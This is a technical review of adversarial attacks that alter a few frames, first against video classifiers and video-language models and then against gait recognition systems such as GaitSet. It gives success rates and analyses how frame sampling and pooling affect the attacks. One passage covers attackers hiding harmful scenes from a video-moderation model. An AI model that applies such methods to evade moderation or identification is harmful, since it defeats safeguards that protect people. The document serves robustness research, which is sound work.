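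These one-frame results are several years old, and newer classifiers haven't been tested in a comparable way. *VCR-Bench* (Plinskiy, Gushchin and colleagues, 2026) provides 30 video classifiers and 14 attacks in a common framework, but presents none of the attacks as a few-frame attack. When an attacker could change every frame by up to 8 out of 255, a basic gradient attack succeeded 93% of the time on average. Plinskiy and colleagues conclude that how a model combines frames matters more than whether it is a convolutional network or a transformer. This agrees with the findings on I3D and SlowFast, but it rests on a ranking of 19 models that differ in many other ways.

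### Video-language models skip most frames

A video-language model is the video counterpart of a vision-language model. It typically processes only a small number of a video's frames, because processing all of them would take too much computation. An altered frame may therefore never reach the model, whereas the classifiers above received short clips whose frames the attacker knew.

Suppose a ten-second video has 300 frames, an attacker alters three of them (1%), and the model picks eight at random. The chance that it picks at least one altered frame is

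$$1 - \binom{297}{8}\Big/\binom{300}{8} \approx 0.078$$

or about 8%. In almost all of those cases it gets one altered frame and seven clean ones. The attacker would have to alter 25 frames for an even chance of reaching the model at all, and 93 frames, nearly a third of the video, for a 95% chance.

Let $J$ be the number of altered frames that the model picks, and $s_j$ the probability of a wrong answer when it has picked $j$ of them. Then

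$$P(\text{wrong answer}) = \sum_j P(J=j)\, s_j$$

The total can be low because the model did not read the altered frames (the first factor) or because it read them and still answered correctly (the second). With three altered frames out of 300, even a perfect perturbation could raise the error rate at most 8 percentage points above $s_0$, the error rate when the model reads only clean frames.

Real models rarely sample frames at random, and many take them at equal intervals, including the first and the last. An attacker who knows the schedule can alter exactly the eight frames the model will sample (2.7% of the video). One who doesn't know it would need to alter about 43 consecutive frames to be sure that the model samples at least one of them. Other models choose frames by their relevance to the question, which the attacker may not know in advance. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *CAVALRY-V*,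 point out that changing specific frames may fail when the target model samples differently, and their own attack alters every frame.

### Do key-frame attacks transfer?

*FMM-Attack* (2024) introduced the idea of key frames to attacks on video-language models. It chooses which frames to alter based on the motion in them. With full access to the model, it made the model give nonsensical or wrong answers by altering fewer than 20% of the frames.

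Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Transferability of Adversarial Attacks in Video-based MLLMs*, tested whether such changes carry over to other models. They computed the changes on each of four video-language models in turn, altering 30% of the frames and shifting pixel values by up to 16 on a 0–255 scale. They counted the attack as successful on 8% to 21% of questions about everyday clips when they tested it on models not used to compute the changes.

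Those figures overstate the effect. An attack counts as a success if a previously correct answer becomes wrong, but overall accuracy on the unseen models never fell by more than half a percentage point and often rose, so about as many wrong answers must have become right. Most of the successes therefore probably come from instability in the answers or in the automatic grading. A control with harmless noise would show how many of them do.

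A second test gives some idea of $s_j$. It attacked Video-LLaMA, which samples eight frames, with full access to the model:

| Share of frames altered | Altered frames among the eight sampled | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.35 | 23.1% |
| 30% | 2.67 | 28.5% |
| 50% | 4.02 | 34.3% |
| 70% | 5.87 | 41.0% |
| 90% | 7.36 | 58.4% |
| 100% | 8.00 | 64.1% |

Huang and colleagues blame a mismatch between the frames the attack picks and those the model samples. But at the 10% setting, an average of 1.35 of the model's eight sampled frames were altered, compared with the 0.8 expected if the attack had picked frames at random.

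The success rates are more informative. Changes built on other models had a success rate of about 21% on Video-LLaMA without changing its accuracy, so 21% is a reasonable estimate of the noise. With one or two altered frames out of eight, a white-box attack did only slightly better. Video-LLaMA must have read no altered frames from some of the videos, but the average suggests that it usually withstood a single altered frame when it did read one. The one-frame results on I3D and SlowFast therefore don't seem to carry over to this model, at least with this attack.

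Huang and colleagues also copied each key frame's change onto its neighbours until every frame had one, so that no model could miss the altered frames. For two attacks built on Video-LLaMA, this raised average success on the three other models by only about 4 points. For their own attack, built on the image-language model BLIP-2, it raised the average over four victims from 32.7% to 58.0%. Missed or outnumbered frames were therefore a large obstacle for the BLIP-2 attack, whose changes transferred well, but the Video-LLaMA attacks transferred badly mainly for other reasons.

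The BLIP-2 attack is also an exception to the rule that key-frame changes transfer poorly. Before the copying step, with 30% of the frames altered, it succeeded on 37.7% of questions for Chat-UniVi, where the estimated noise is 8% to 9%, and on 23.3% for LLaVA-NeXT-Video, where the noise is 15% to 19%. But 30% is a large share of the frames, so these results don't show that altering a single frame would transfer as well.

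*Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models* (Bin Jahlan, Alhothali and Alhothali, 2026) reports higher rates on driving videos. The first stage of its attack perturbs detected objects in the frames that best match a caption, and it succeeded on 32.6% of videos for Video-LLaVA and 45% for Qwen2.5-VL. A second stage, which disrupts the similarity between consecutive frames, raised the rates to 71% and 84.2%. That stage targets motion between frames throughout the clip, so the higher figures are weak evidence for few-frame attacks. The measure of success is also loose, because it is based on the word overlap between descriptions before and after the attack, which a harmless rewording can also lower.

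### Why a model can read an altered frame and ignore it

Averaging is the simplest reason that changing a single frame may have little effect. If a model averages the features of eight frames and the attack shifts one frame's features by $d$, the average moves by only $d/8$. The attacker would have to shift that frame's features by $8d$ to match the effect of shifting all eight frames' features by $d$. A recurrent network can carry the change forward instead of diluting it this way. *VidDoS* (2026), a study of attacks that make video models produce very long answers, attributes the weak results of changes tailored to single frames to smoothing of the kind that averaging causes. However, it infers this from a comparison of attacks that doesn't isolate the averaging step.

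*Do Input-Level Defenses Transfer to Observation-Level Attacks on VideoLLMs?* (Zhu, Song and colleagues, September 2026) gives more direct evidence about what happens inside the models. It studies defences against attackers who hide harmful scenes from a model that moderates videos. It distinguishes omission, where the model never samples the scene, from suppression, where the model samples the scene but loses it in later processing. Both help an attacker who wants to hide content, but they are obstacles for one who needs a few altered frames to change the model's answer.

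Zhu and colleagues tested suppression by switching off token compression, the step that shrinks each frame's representation to save computation. With two defences against overlaid scenes in use, detection rose from 4.8% to 11.0%. Compression was therefore discarding usable information from frames the model had sampled.

The study can't show how often a model would resist a small perturbation, because it used visible scenes instead of adversarial noise and included only videos where the hiding had already worked. A white-box attacker can also optimise a perturbation to survive compression, whereas an ordinary scene isn't optimised for that.

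Sampling also affects defences. A filter that replaces each pixel with its median over neighbouring frames should remove most of a one-frame change in a still scene if it runs on the full video. After sampling, neighbouring frames can be seconds apart and show different things. Zhu and colleagues found that a defence based on motion between frames did no better than defences that treat each frame separately, which they attribute to the gap between sampled frames. Plinskiy and colleagues tested a temporal median filter only against attacks that changed every frame, and it did not help.

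## Attacks that alter a few frames of a walking sequence in gait recognition

Gait recognition identifies people by the way they walk. It is attractive for surveillance and criminal investigation because a camera can record a walk from far away and without the person's cooperation. The input is a sequence of frames, so an attacker can again try to cause an error by altering only a few of them. The attacks differ from those on action recognition because the frames are nearly black and white and the model compares recordings of people instead of choosing from a fixed list of labels.

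### Silhouettes, probes and galleries

Most gait recognition systems first reduce each video frame to a silhouette, with the walker in white on a black background. A network then turns the whole sequence into a list of numbers called a feature vector. To identify someone, the system compares the vector of the new recording (the probe) with those of stored recordings of known people (the gallery) and returns the person with the closest match. Rank-1 accuracy is the share of probes for which the system returns the right person.

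There are no class scores here, but the margin has a natural counterpart. If $f$ is the network, $d$ a distance between feature vectors and $Y_j$ the recordings in the gallery, it is

$$m(X) = \min_{j\ \text{wrong person}} d\big(f(X), f(Y_j)\big) - \min_{j\ \text{right person}} d\big(f(X), f(Y_j)\big)$$

and the system errs when this is negative.

The standard dataset for testing the attacks below is CASIA-B, which shows 124 people from 11 camera angles, walking normally, with a bag and in a coat. Researchers usually train on the first 74 people and test on the other 50. The gallery contains four normal walks per person, and the tests leave out comparisons between recordings from the same angle.

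The attacks below involve three models, which combine frames in different ways:

- **GaitSet** ignores the order of the frames. Chao, He and colleagues (2018), in *GaitSet*, reason that the shape of a silhouette already shows which part of the stride it belongs to. Their network processes each 64 by 44 silhouette separately and then keeps, for every feature, the largest value found in any frame. It identified 95.0% of normal walkers, 87.2% of those with bags and 70.4% of those in coats.
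- **SelfGait** uses the order. The model that Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2021), in *SelfGait*, describe applies convolutions to short windows, each consisting of a frame and its two neighbours, and then pools the results over time.
- **GaitGAN** works from one picture, the gait energy image, which is the average of the aligned silhouettes. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *GaitGAN*, use a generative network to remove the effects of camera angle, clothing and bags from that picture.

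### Why faint noise suits silhouettes badly

Most attacks on photographs and videos change pixel values slightly. A silhouette should contain only black (0) and white (1), so a background pixel changed from 0 to 0.1 becomes dark grey, and a system that rounds every pixel to black or white will turn it back to 0. Only a change that flips the pixel survives rounding, and it leaves a white speck in the background or a hole in the body.

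In practice, silhouettes are not perfectly black and white. Duan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *GaitProtector*, found intermediate greys in about 2.8% of the pixels in CASIA-B and a medical gait dataset, and they note that most recognition models don't round their input to black or white. Faint noise can therefore work in a laboratory test where the attacker feeds altered silhouettes straight to the model. In a deployed system, the attacker may be able to change only the colour video, and the noise would then have to survive silhouette extraction.

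Silhouettes also give an attacker an advantage because one walker's outline looks much like another's. An attacker can replace an entire frame with a different silhouette and the result still looks like a person walking, whereas anyone would notice if a picture of a cat were replaced with one of a dog.

### Searching for a harmful silhouette

*Temporal Sparse Adversarial Attack on Gait Recognition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack that alters a limited number of frames in a walking sequence. The attack can change every pixel of a chosen frame by any amount, but each new frame must look like a real silhouette. The same team later developed TSAA.

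To meet the second requirement, they trained a generative adversarial network on silhouettes. Its generator $G$ turns 128 random numbers, known as the latent input, into a silhouette, and its discriminator learns to tell generated silhouettes from real ones. The attack searches for a latent input that produces a silhouette that disrupts recognition, rather than editing pixels directly.

Let the sequence have $N$ frames, of which the attacker may alter $K$. The mask $M_n$ is 0 for the chosen frames and 1 for the rest, and the attacked sequence is

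$$X^*_n = (1 - M_n)\,G(z_n) + M_n X_n$$

where $z_n$ is the latent input for frame $n$. The published formula has $M$ and $1-M$ the other way round, which contradicts the paper's own definition of the mask and would replace every frame *except* the chosen ones.

The search starts from random latent inputs $Z$ and tries to increase an objective $J$ with two parts. The first is the cosine distance between the features of the original and attacked sequences, which is large when their feature vectors point in different directions. The second is a discriminator term, which rewards silhouettes that the discriminator takes for real. Each of the 100 iterations computes the gradient of $J$ through the recognition model and the generator, adds it to a running total $g$, and takes a step of fixed size:

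$$g \leftarrow \mu g + \frac{\nabla_Z J}{\|\nabla_Z J\|_1}, \qquad Z \leftarrow Z + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g)$$

with $\mu = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$. In 100 steps, a latent number can move by as much as 10, whereas the generator trained on numbers that rarely lie further than 3 from zero. The discriminator term probably helps to keep the search away from inputs that produce misshapen bodies. The first version of the paper had no such term, and it shows some silhouettes that barely look human.

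The untargeted attack only pushes the features away from their original values, so it doesn't need the gallery. It succeeds if the features end up closer to another person's.

The attacker can also insert the generated frames between the original ones rather than replace any. For an attacker who can tamper with the video but not the silhouettes, He and colleagues trained SPADE, an image generator, to turn altered silhouettes into realistic video frames.

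### Results on GaitSet

He et al. attacked GaitSet, then the leading gait recogniser, with full access to the model. In the first version of their paper, they report a 76.8% success rate from altering one fortieth of the frames.

Two controls replaced the same number of frames, one with real silhouettes of other people and the other with silhouettes generated from random latent inputs. Both lowered GaitSet's accuracy only slightly, while the optimised frames lowered it dramatically. Some of the random silhouettes were visibly poor, and GaitSet still identified the walker in the published examples. The large drop therefore depends on the optimisation, since inserting another person's silhouette or a poorly generated one is not enough to cause it.

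In a separate test, He and colleagues inserted frames into sequences of 30. One inserted frame fooled GaitSet 52.49% of the time, two frames 85.27%, three frames 96.29% and five frames 99.44%. When they added frames one at a time until the attack worked, they needed 1.6 frames on average.

Inserting one frame succeeds less often than the 76.8% reached by altering one fortieth of the frames, even though the inserted frame makes up a larger share of its sequence (3.2%). The number of altered frames may explain this. The altered-frame test used complete recordings, where one fortieth of an 80-frame recording would be two frames. GaitSet takes a maximum over frames, so adding clean frames does little to weaken the effect of an altered one, and the number of altered frames could matter more than their share of the sequence.

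Making GaitSet pick one particular wrong person was harder. These are the targeted success rates, averaged over the camera angles:

| Share of frames altered | Normal walking | With a bag | In a coat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/40 | 15.1% | 18.5% | 22.9% |
| 1/20 | 37.6% | 43.2% | 45.5% |
| 1/10 | 65.6% | 68.0% | 69.3% |

With 50 people in the gallery, a random choice would hit the target 2% of the time. The camera angle mattered most at the smallest budget. When it altered one fortieth of the frames in normal walking, the attack succeeded on 34.6% of recordings at 0° (filmed from directly in front or behind) but only 7.7% at 72°. GaitSet is also less accurate on unaltered recordings at 0° and 180°, and the two controls did more harm there, so those recordings probably have smaller margins before any attack.

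*Attacking Gait Recognition Systems via Silhouette Guided GANs*, by Jia and colleagues, describes an earlier spoofing attack that generates an entire fake video. In a comparison by He and colleagues, that attack passed one person off as another 82.0% of the time, while their own attack reached 78.0% by altering 20% of the frames.

The generator-based attack lowered GaitSet's accuracy more in every setting than three standard gradient attacks that could change any pixel of the same frames by any amount. A perfect pixel search would have done at least as well, because the pixel attacks could produce every silhouette that the generator can draw. The two iterative pixel attacks ran for only 20 iterations, compared with 100 for the generator-based attack, so the result probably shows that those searches worked poorly on silhouettes, not that realistic frames are inherently more harmful. Realistic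 frames are still harder to notice, since the pixel attacks left obvious noise.

He and colleagues acknowledge that the walker's pose in the generated silhouettes can jump between an altered frame and its neighbours. GaitSet cannot detect these jumps because it ignores the order of frames, but a separate check for implausible movement might.

### A model that uses order, and a second dataset

SelfGait might seem harder to fool with a few stray frames, because it looks at how neighbouring frames relate. He and colleagues took 30 consecutive frames and inserted four adversarial ones, which made up 11.8% of the new sequence. They tried nine fixed arrangements:

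| Walking condition | Accuracy with no inserted frames | Accuracy with four inserted frames |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 91.1% | 17.7–20.0% |
| With a bag | 84.7% | 11.2–14.6% |
| In a coat | 74.3% | 9.6–12.7% |

Interrupting the walk can't be the main reason that inserting frames harms SelfGait. The attack worked equally well when all four frames came before the first original frame or after the last, and both arrangements leave the original 30 frames in one unbroken run. The test had no control with harmless frames to measure the effect of interruption directly.

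The position of the altered frames had little effect, and spreading them out did not increase the damage, even though it affects more of SelfGait's windows. Four separate frames in the middle of a sequence can each affect three windows, or 12 in all, while four adjacent frames affect only six. The damage therefore doesn't seem to grow with the number of affected windows, possibly because a few extreme values in any window are enough to change the features after pooling.

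The second dataset, CASIA-A, tests whether the attack depends on the people in CASIA-B. In the first version of the paper, the generator had trained on all 124 people in CASIA-B, including the 50 whose recordings it helped to attack. For the CASIA-A test, GaitSet and the generator both trained only on CASIA-B's training set. GaitSet identified 67.8% of the unaltered walks, 28.3% with one fortieth of the frames altered, 15.6% with one twentieth and 6.1% with one tenth. (The paper prints 5.11% for the last figure, but its results for the three camera angles average 6.11%.)

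GaitSet was already much less accurate on this unfamiliar dataset, so its margins were probably small, which would make untargeted errors easy to cause. The targeted results are better evidence that the attack carries over to new people. At the same three budgets, they were 17.2%, 36.1% and 68.3%, close to those on CASIA-B. The test is small, though. All the per-angle figures are multiples of 1/60, as they would be with 20 people and three probe recordings per person at each angle.

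Both experiments attacked a model directly. They show that the method works on different models and people, but they don't test whether frames made to fool one model also fool another.

### Why GaitGAN resisted the altered frames

He and colleagues tested transfer by giving GaitGAN sequences in which they had altered one fortieth of the frames to fool GaitSet. GaitGAN's accuracy on normal walks fell only from 52.2% to 49.1%. The largest drop at any camera angle was 4.5 percentage points. They attribute this resistance to the averaging in the gait energy image.

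Averaging dilutes a single altered frame here as it does in video models, but for silhouettes the effect has a firm limit. The gait energy image is

$$A = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} X_n$$

Silhouette pixels lie between 0 and 1, so replacing $K$ of the $N$ frames changes each pixel of the average $A$ by at most $K/N$. Altering one frame in 40, however drastically, changes each pixel of $A$ by at most 1/40.

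GaitSet instead keeps the maximum of each feature $\phi_j$ over the frames. If the attacker replaces frame $k$ with $X_k^*$, the result is

$$v_j^* = \max\Big(\phi_j(X_k^*),\ \max_{n \neq k} \phi_j(X_n)\Big)$$

Suppose a feature has the value 0.5 in 39 clean frames and 2.0 in the altered one. The maximum rises to 2.0, which keeps the whole change, while the average would rise only to 0.5375.

Because GaitSet takes the maximum of each feature across frames, one altered frame can raise a pooled feature as far as the network allows but can't lower it below the highest value in the clean frames. An attack on GaitSet therefore works mainly by raising pooled features, and inserted frames can only raise them. This may be why real silhouettes of other people did so little harm. Their feature values are ordinary, and few would exceed the maximum over dozens of clean frames.

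Averaging silhouettes lowers accuracy, however. Chao and colleagues trained the same network on sets of silhouettes and on gait energy images. The set version identified 91.3% of normal walkers and 67.1% of those in coats, and the averaged version 80.4% and 40.8%. The network can also average or take the median of the *features*, which costs less:

| How GaitSet combines features | Normal walking | In a coat |
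|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 93.2% | 70.2% |
| Average | 90.0% | 57.1% |
| Median | 89.5% | 53.5% |

*Feature Map Pooling for Cross-View Gait Recognition Based on Silhouette Sequence Images* (2017) likewise found the average about 5% less accurate than the maximum, so designers had good reasons for choosing the maximum. But averaging features gives weaker protection than averaging pixels because features, unlike pixels, are not capped at 1, and a single frame with an extreme value can still move the average a long way. The median is safer, since one altered frame can only shift it to a neighbouring value in the ranked list. Chao and colleagues measured accuracy only on clean sequences, so how well the average or the median would resist an attack is an open question.

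The experiment is weak evidence for the averaging argument. GaitGAN was the only target model, and it identified barely half of the unaltered walks, and only 25.8% at 90°. It also differs from GaitSet in much more than averaging, including the generative network that processes the gait energy image. The frames might have failed on any model with different weights. Testing them on a second model that takes a maximum, or attacking both versions of Chao and colleagues' network, would help settle whether averaging was the cause. The experiment also had no control with real or random frames for GaitGAN, so even the 3.1-point drop may not be due to adversarial transfer.

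The result also does not show that a gait energy image would resist an attacker who targets it directly. A limit of 1/40 is about 6.4 steps out of 255, and it applies to every pixel of the averaged picture. That is close to the cap of 8 steps at which dense attacks routinely fool ordinary image classifiers. The gait attacker has less freedom, because a single replacement frame can only brighten pixels that were black in the original frame and darken those that were white, and it must still look like a person. If the attacker replaces one tenth of the frames, the limit rises to 25.5 steps. Averaging could therefore turn a few-frame attack into a dense attack with a small cap, which may not be much harder for the attacker.

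### Edges, privacy and the newer models

Later attacks are fitted more closely to the shape of the silhouette. In *Edge-Oriented Adversarial Attack for Deep Gait Recognition*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2024) place noise along the edges of the body and limit it in both space and time. Changes there should be harder to notice than a white speck in an empty background, because the software that extracts silhouettes often gets the outline slightly wrong anyway. The attack can be targeted or untargeted, and they report high success rates on laboratory datasets and on recordings made in the wild.

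The same techniques can protect people from recognition. *Sparse Silhouette Jump* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents a sparse attack on black-and-white images designed for this purpose. Duan and colleagues developed GaitProtector to let hospitals and researchers share silhouettes without revealing whose they are. It uses a video diffusion model, which generates clips by gradually removing noise, and searches the model's latent space for a sequence with features less like the original person's and more like a chosen target's.

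GaitProtector alters all 30 frames of a sequence, so it is not a sparse attack, but it provides a transfer test on newer models. For each victim, the search used two other recognisers as source models, and those had trained on a different dataset. The test covered 120 pairs of source and target recordings, and Duan and colleagues rounded every pixel to black or white before recognition:

| Victim | Correctly identified before | Correctly identified after | Identified as the chosen target |
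|---|---|---|---|
| DeepGaitV2 | 89.6% | 15.0% | 56.7% |
| SwinGait | 85.9% | 13.3% | 53.3% |
| GaitBase | 86.1% | 31.7% | 32.5% |

Changes to silhouettes can transfer between gait models, even in a targeted attack, so the GaitGAN result can't reflect a general failure of transfer in gait recognition. However, the two tests differ in the share of frames altered, the number of source models and the type of victim. Rounding the pixels to black or white lowered GaitProtector's average targeted success only from 52.5% to 47.5%, so most of its effect comes from changes in shape. The same check would show whether He and colleagues' generated frames rely on intermediate greys.

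*RobustGait* (Sayera, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) tested six models against accidental damage rather than deliberate attacks. It applied 15 kinds of corruption to the colour video before extracting silhouettes. The temporal corruptions, which included frozen frames and changes in the sampling rate, lowered accuracy on CASIA-B by an average of 19 percentage points for SwinGait, 23 for GaitSet, 24 for GaitPart, 28 for GaitBase, 34 for DeepGaitV2 and 48 for GaitGL.

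GaitSet was one of the most stable models when frames froze or went missing, yet one adversarial frame among 30 clean ones fooled it more than half the time. GaitSet's use of the maximum over frames could explain both results. A repeated frame leaves the maximum unchanged, and a missing one matters little if the remaining frames show similar poses. Chao and colleagues found that GaitSet still reached 82% accuracy with only seven silhouettes. But the maximum also keeps any extreme value from a single bad frame. Good performance under accidental temporal noise is therefore no evidence that a model will resist an attack on a few frames.

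GaitSet is no longer a strong standard, particularly outside the laboratory. Fan, Liang and colleagues (2022) report in *OpenGait* that most existing gait models lose more than 40% of their accuracy when moved from indoor to outdoor datasets. On Gait3D, an outdoor dataset, GaitSet identified 44.3% of walkers, while a silhouette model using the network from their GaitBase model identified 56.5%.

There appears to be no published few-frame test of GaitBase, DeepGaitV2 or SwinGait, although Hou and colleagues may have included newer models in theirs. Like GaitSet, GaitBase takes a maximum over frames, so a single altered frame could in principle affect it as strongly. The model in *GaitGL* (2022) also ends with a maximum over time, but it first applies convolutions that mix neighbouring frames, so one altered frame can change the features of several. The effect on SwinGait is harder to predict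 because its attention layers compare frames across the whole sequence. Sayera and colleagues say this design lets clean frames compensate for corrupted ones, but an attacker with access to the model could search for a frame that receives most of the model's attention weight.
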